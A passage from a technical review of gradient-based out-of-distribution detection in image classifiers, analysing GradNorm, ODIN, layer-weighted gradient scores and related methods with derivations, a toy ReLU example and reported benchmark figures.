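In the 2026 experiment, MSP did better on CIFAR-10 without the feature norm. GradNorm gives that norm more weight, which suggests that it should do badly on CIFAR and better on ImageNet. This is consistent with Zhang and Xiang's results on CIFAR-100, where both GradNorm and the norm alone were weak until they changed the training.

Results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. GradNorm beat the energy score on the 20-layer ResNet that Huang and colleagues used, so the norm was presumably useful there. Yu and colleagues found the norm unreliable in the last block of a ResNet-18, while Park and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of 0.933 for the norm of the pooled features in their ResNet-18. The OOD sets differ between these studies, but training and architecture seem to matter at least as much as the dataset, so it is too broad to say that simple datasets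 don't need the norm.

Neither the 2026 paper nor the work on block selection tested GradNorm. GradNorm's two factors have been measured directly in only a few networks. For the others, including those where GradNorm fails worst, the link between its failures and the feature norm is inferred.

GradNorm's performance also varied with the width of the network. Its FPR95 was about ten points worse on the triple-width ResNetv2-101 that Huang and colleagues tested. Having more features to add up can't explain this by itself, because tripling every image's norm leaves the ranking unchanged. The norm, the output term or both must vary differently between images in the wider network.

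One possible explanation is that the wide network has more directions in which h can move without affecting p. Both networks have 1,000 classes, but the standard one has 2,048 features and the wide one has 6,144, so the number of independent directions of this kind grows from at least 1,049 to at least 5,145. Variation along them can change the norm without changing the prediction, and some of it may be unrelated to whether an image is familiar. Park and colleagues (2023) saw something similar when they varied only the width of the last hidden layer in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The plain L1 norm was more sensitive to the width than NAN, which divides by the number of active neurons. But Huang and colleagues compared single trained networks, so a difference of ten points between two of them could have other causes.

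## Do gradients from earlier layers or the input carry something more?

A last-layer gradient norm reduces to h and p because only one linear layer separates the features from the logits. An earlier layer's gradient also depends on how the rest of the network turns a change in that layer into a change in the output. h and z don't determine this, so the gradient can differ between two images with the same features and logits. There is little evidence on whether this difference helps detect OOD images.

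### Where the reduction stops

Take any fully connected layer, which multiplies its incoming activations a by a weight matrix M to give s = Ma. For one image, the gradient is still an outer product:

∂L/∂M = δaᵀ, where δ = Jᵀg

The gradient's L1 norm is ‖δ‖₁‖a‖₁. Again, g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each entry of s. The vector δ is the error signal that backpropagation passes to the layer. In the last layer, s is z, so J is the identity matrix and δ equals g.

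In a ReLU network, J is the product of the later layers' weight matrices, with the contributions of neurons that are off removed. The weights are the same for every image, so J changes only with which neurons are on, and different patterns of active neurons can produce the same h.

A tiny network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU layers, two classes and no biases shows this. The first hidden layer computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂). The second adds these two values to give a single feature h, and the logits are (h, 0).

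| | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer activations | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Feature h | 2 | 2 |
| Logits | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Last-layer gradient, L1 norm (GradNorm) | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Second-layer gradient, L1 norm | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| First-layer gradient, L1 norm | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Input gradient, L1 norm | 1.14 | 0.76 |

No score computed from h and z can distinguish the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the first-layer gradient is twice as large for (0, 1). Both inputs have length 1, so the difference comes entirely from the error signal, which passes through one active neuron for (1, 0) and two for (0, 1). The gradient with respect to the input is instead larger for (1, 0).

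Counting the active first-layer neurons would also separate them, without a backward pass. The activations and weights determine J, so backpropagation is only one way of summarising them. The new factor is also not independent of the old ones. With GradNorm's loss, the backward pass starts from p − 1/C for each class, so if the output is exactly uniform, the gradient is zero in every layer.

Most layers in an image classifier are convolutions, where the gradient norm isn't determined even by the product of the activation and error-signal norms, because contributions from different positions can cancel. Suppose one weight acts at two positions, both with activation 1. Error signals of 1 and 1 give a gradient of 2, while error signals of 1 and −1 give 0. The product of the L1 norms is 4 in both cases. The gradient of a convolution therefore also depends on whether the error signals at different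 positions agree in sign.

### Gradients with respect to the features

With a linear head, the gradient of the energy with respect to the features h is Wᵀp, the average of the class weight vectors weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of a single logit is that class's weight vector. These gradients depend on the image only through p or the predicted class, so they contain less information about it than the last-layer weight gradient, which also includes h.

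Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) build a detector on such a gradient in *Gradient Short-Circuit*. They observe that gradients at neighbouring points agree for ID images and conflict for OOD images. Their method differentiates the predicted class's logit with respect to a feature vector, sets the 5% of features with the largest derivatives to zero, and computes energy from the changed logits. They reason that high confidence on an OOD image often comes from a few accidental activations, whereas more features support the prediction on an ID image.

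For the convolutional networks, the feature vector is h, so the derivatives are the entries of the predicted class's weight vector, which are fixed once training ends. All images with the same predicted class therefore have the same gradient at this layer, and the method removes the same features from each of them, which one could list in advance.

Gu and colleagues avoid a second forward pass by approximating the changed logits to first order, and they bound the approximation error, which is zero when the head is linear. They measured a running time 1.98 times that of MSP, but looking up a list and subtracting about a hundred features' contributions to the logits should take far less time. For transformers, they differentiate with respect to the final encoder output. If layer normalisation sits between that output and the head, the gradient also depends on the output vector's mean and spread,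 which are also available from a forward pass.

The reported results are strong. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-101, the method's average FPR95 was 7.91, against 13.92 for the best rival and 26.55 for energy. Its ImageNet results need more caution, because the tables for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 give identical figures for six of the baselines, down to the standard deviations, which two different networks would not produce. Both sets of results are evidence for removing certain features before computing energy, not for information in the gradient.

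*TriScore* (2026) uses a feature gradient to estimate how close an image is to a decision boundary, dividing a squared gap by the squared length of the gradient. For this score, it matters little which layer the gradient is taken from. Across layers, the overall AUROC ranged from 0.797 to 0.805 in the clean setting and from 0.621 to 0.641 in the adversarial one.

### Gradients with respect to the image

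The input gradient is Jᵀg, where J is the Jacobian of the whole network, from pixels to logits. No identity reduces it to h and z. ODIN, an OOD detection method older than GradNorm, uses the input gradient.

ODIN changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the predicted class's probability, then takes the softmax score of the altered image. Huang and colleagues point out that this uses the gradient only implicitly, since the final score still comes from the output. To first order, however, the size of the gradient enters the score directly:

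log p_max(altered image) ≈ log p_max(x) + ε‖∂ log p_max/∂x‖₁

The alteration helps if this input gradient tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images. That is doubtful at the normal temperature, because p_max approaches 1 for ID images, which shrinks the gradient. ODIN also divides the logits by a high temperature, which flattens p and largely removes the shrinkage.

ODIN's gains over MSP are hard to attribute to the gradient because ODIN also uses temperature scaling. Its results against energy are mixed. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found that ODIN's average FPR95 was about two points worse than energy's with both ResNetv2-101 and DenseNet-121. On CIFAR-100, Gu and colleagues found ODIN about ten points better than energy, at 58.14 against 68.45, but ASH, a forward-only method that reshapes the activations, reached 41.40. ODIN also needs extra forward and backward passes,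 and took about three times as long as MSP. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that two newer methods that use gradients to modify the input, IODIN (2024) and AdaSCALE (2025), need extra passes too.

Random noise can measure much the same thing without backpropagation. Wang and Ji tested a score that adds small random noise to the image 100 times and averages the KL divergence between the new and the original predictions. If the noise has variance σ² in every pixel, the average is approximately

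(σ²/2) Σ_k p_k ‖∂ log p_k/∂x‖₂²

This is ExGrad with input gradients instead of weight gradients and a squared L2 norm instead of L1. So even when no exact formula lets us avoid computing the gradient, repeated forward passes can estimate its size.

This score shows that input sensitivity carries information the output lacks, but that it detects OOD inputs inconsistently. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.865, against 0.534 for the entropy of p, another measure of how evenly the output is spread. With SVHN as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.728, against 0.896 for entropy. It beat entropy on only two of eight pairs, both with SVHN as the OOD set.

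### What depth adds to a plain norm

Huang and colleagues computed GradNorm with gradients from different parts of their ImageNet network, which consists of four blocks and the last layer:

| Gradients from | Average FPR95 in % | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 73.52 | 0.764 |
| Block 2 | 74.34 | 0.766 |
| Block 3 | 71.73 | 0.781 |
| Block 4 | 65.07 | 0.851 |
| All parameters | 69.35 | 0.811 |
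| Last layer | 54.70 | 0.863 |

The gradient of block 4 beats energy on the same network by both measures. But the gradients of the first three blocks have lower AUROCs than the output term V alone (0.817), so they separate the images less well than the output error from which they start. Backpropagating that error through the network adds variation that has little to do with whether an image is familiar.

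In Huang and colleagues' test, the last layer gave the best single L1 norm with a uniform target on this network. The test did not combine the last layer with a separately scaled norm from block 4. These results are too narrow to support their conclusion that last-layer gradients will always perform best.

Igoe and colleagues compared all-layer and last-layer versions of seven gradient scores on the small datasets. Using all layers lowered the mean AUROC of four scores by 0.014 to 0.025 and raised that of the other three by at most 0.011. GradNorm's fell from 0.906 to 0.892, while ExGrad's rose slightly. The three scores that improved all average norms over labels drawn from p. Igoe and colleagues consider these results evidence against the feature-extraction hypothesis.

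However, a plain norm is a poor way to look for a signal in the earlier layers. The L1 norm over all parameters is the sum of the layers' norms, so layers with many weights or large derivatives dominate it. Suppose one layer's norm varies between 900 and 1,100 whether or not the image is familiar, and another's is about 2 for familiar images and 3 for unfamiliar ones. The second layer separates the images perfectly, but in the sum, the first layer's variation hides the difference of 1. This looks like what happened in the ImageNet ablation, where the all-parameter norm includes the last layer's gradient but has an AUROC 0.052 lower than the last layer's norm alone.

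### Weighting the layers

Wang and Ji multiply layer l's gradient norm by exp(λl), so that later layers count more. They argue that early layers respond to edges and textures, while gradients closer to the output reflect how hard the input is to classify. Lee and AlRegib expected almost the reverse, that unfamiliar images would require changes in the feature-extracting layers.

Their base score, REGrad, resembles ExGrad but uses squared L2 norms and weights each label by √p_k instead of p_k, so that the top class dominates less. As λ approaches 0 all layers count equally, and as it grows without limit only the last layer remains. The last-layer version again has a closed form. Biases aside, it is

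‖h‖₂² Σ_c √p_c (Σ_k p_k² + 1 − 2p_c)

This makes the last-layer column below a forward-only control for the other two:

| AUROC, ID / OOD | All layers equal | Last layer only | Chosen weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / Omniglot | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.980 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.902 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
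| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.814 | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.790 | 0.769 | 0.790 |
| Mean | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.907 |

The chosen weighting beats the last layer on all seven pairs, by 0.010 on average, so the earlier gradients seem to add something. On two pairs the gain exceeds 0.02, which is more than the variation Wang and Ji report between training runs for their full method. Part of the average gain may come from tuning, because they chose λ by its performance across their experiments.

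The CIFAR-100 / SVHN pair shows the swamping effect most clearly. Weighting raises the AUROC from 0.814 to 0.873, but the last layer alone reaches 0.867, so nearly all of the improvement comes from reducing the weight of the earlier layers. This experiment used a 152-layer ResNet and λ = 0.4. If l counts individual layers, a layer ten places before the last has only 2% of the last layer's weight.

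Comparisons with other kinds of score are less convincing. Wang and Ji's full method, which also averages gradients over 100 noisy copies of the image, had an AUROC of 0.881 on CIFAR-100 / SVHN, against 0.503 for V. But outputs that do no better than guessing are an unusually weak baseline, and the comparison includes neither energy nor any method based on distances between features. GradNorm's AUROCs in the same experiments were between 0.106 and 0.275, which suggests that its sign was reversed, since Wang and Ji treat larger gradients as evidence that an input is OOD. Flipping the sign would give GradNorm 0.893 on CIFAR-100 / SVHN, slightly above their full method, but it would still be behind on the other seven pairs. This explanation fits their vision transformer less well, because GradNorm's AUROCs there were between 0.53 and 0.73 without flipping the sign.

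Scores of this type are also slow to compute because they need a gradient for every class. On ImageNet, that means 1,000 backward passes per image, and Wang and Ji tested at most 100 classes. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, entropy took 3 seconds and the layer-weighted score took 29, but part of that gap arose because Wang and Ji processed the gradients one image at a time.

### Judging each layer by its own scale

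Another way to prevent swamping is to compare each layer's gradient with its usual size. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues did this in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) for generative models, which learn the distribution of the training images without class labels. The loss is the image's negative log-likelihood, so it needs no artificial target.

They found that gradient norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers. The norms of adjacent layers are strongly correlated, but the correlation falls quickly with distance, so layers far apart can contribute different information. Their score works as follows:

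1. Compute the squared L2 norm f_j of each layer's gradient and take its logarithm.
2. On held-out ID images, estimate the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of log f_j for each layer.
3. For a new image, treat the layers as independent and compute how improbable all the values are together.

Apart from constants, the third step ranks images by

Σ_j ((log f_j − μ_j)/σ_j)²

A layer with tiny gradients now counts as much as one with huge gradients. Squaring also makes an unusually small gradient as suspicious as an unusually large one, so the method doesn't have to assume which way unfamiliar images will differ. This is an advantage because the sign of that difference has often caused trouble for classifier gradients.

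Dauncey and colleagues compared their gradient score with the typicality test, which flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. With Glow models, which have 1,353 layers, and one image tested at a time, the gradient score had the higher AUROC on 17 of 20 dataset pairs. With CelebA (faces) as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.946, against 0.773 for the typicality test. It still did poorly on some pairs. For example, its AUROC was 0.300 for a model trained on small ImageNet pictures and tested on CelebA. With diffusion models, which had 276 layers, neither method was consistently better, although the gradient score had the higher average. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also uses these logarithmic gradient norms as an OOD score.

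This is good evidence that layer-wise gradients can contain more information than a model's final output, but the typicality test uses only one number from that output. The experiments don't show that the gradients beat activations from the same layers. They also didn't involve classifiers, which would require choosing a target and for which scores such as energy are much stronger baselines.

### Depth without gradients

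Earlier layers can help detect out-of-distribution inputs without a backward pass. Jaziri and colleagues give a general reason to look at several depths. A few black pixels are obvious in the image but may barely change the later layers, while an adversarial image, slightly altered to fool the network, looks normal but produces very different activations.

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improved detection by combining activations from groups of intermediate layers, though they also added a term to the training loss. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) uses an entropy-based criterion to select and combine informative layers without training. It reports consistent gains on OOD images both similar to and very different from the ID data, especially for contrastively trained models such as CLIP. The block norm that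 Yu and colleagues selected is another example.

A layer's gradient contains its incoming activations, so a gain from using earlier layers' gradients could come from the activations alone. A fair test would compare ‖a‖₁‖δ‖₁ with ‖a‖₁V at the same fully connected layer, because both products use the same activations and output error, but only the first includes the Jacobian. None of the gradient studies above ran this comparison.

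Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors in 2026, but GradNorm was the only gradient method among them, so they didn't test layer-wise gradient scores.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how sensitive the whole network is to changes in its weights. The method creates altered versions of the weights by continuing training with added noise, then uses KL divergence to measure how far each version moves the prediction for an image. For small changes, this movement depends on the same derivatives as a parameter gradient. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the online version was competitive with the standard post hoc detectors but did not beat the best of them. An offline version, which maps the responses into a lower-dimensional space and looks at nearest neighbours, beat them on OOD images very different from the ID data.
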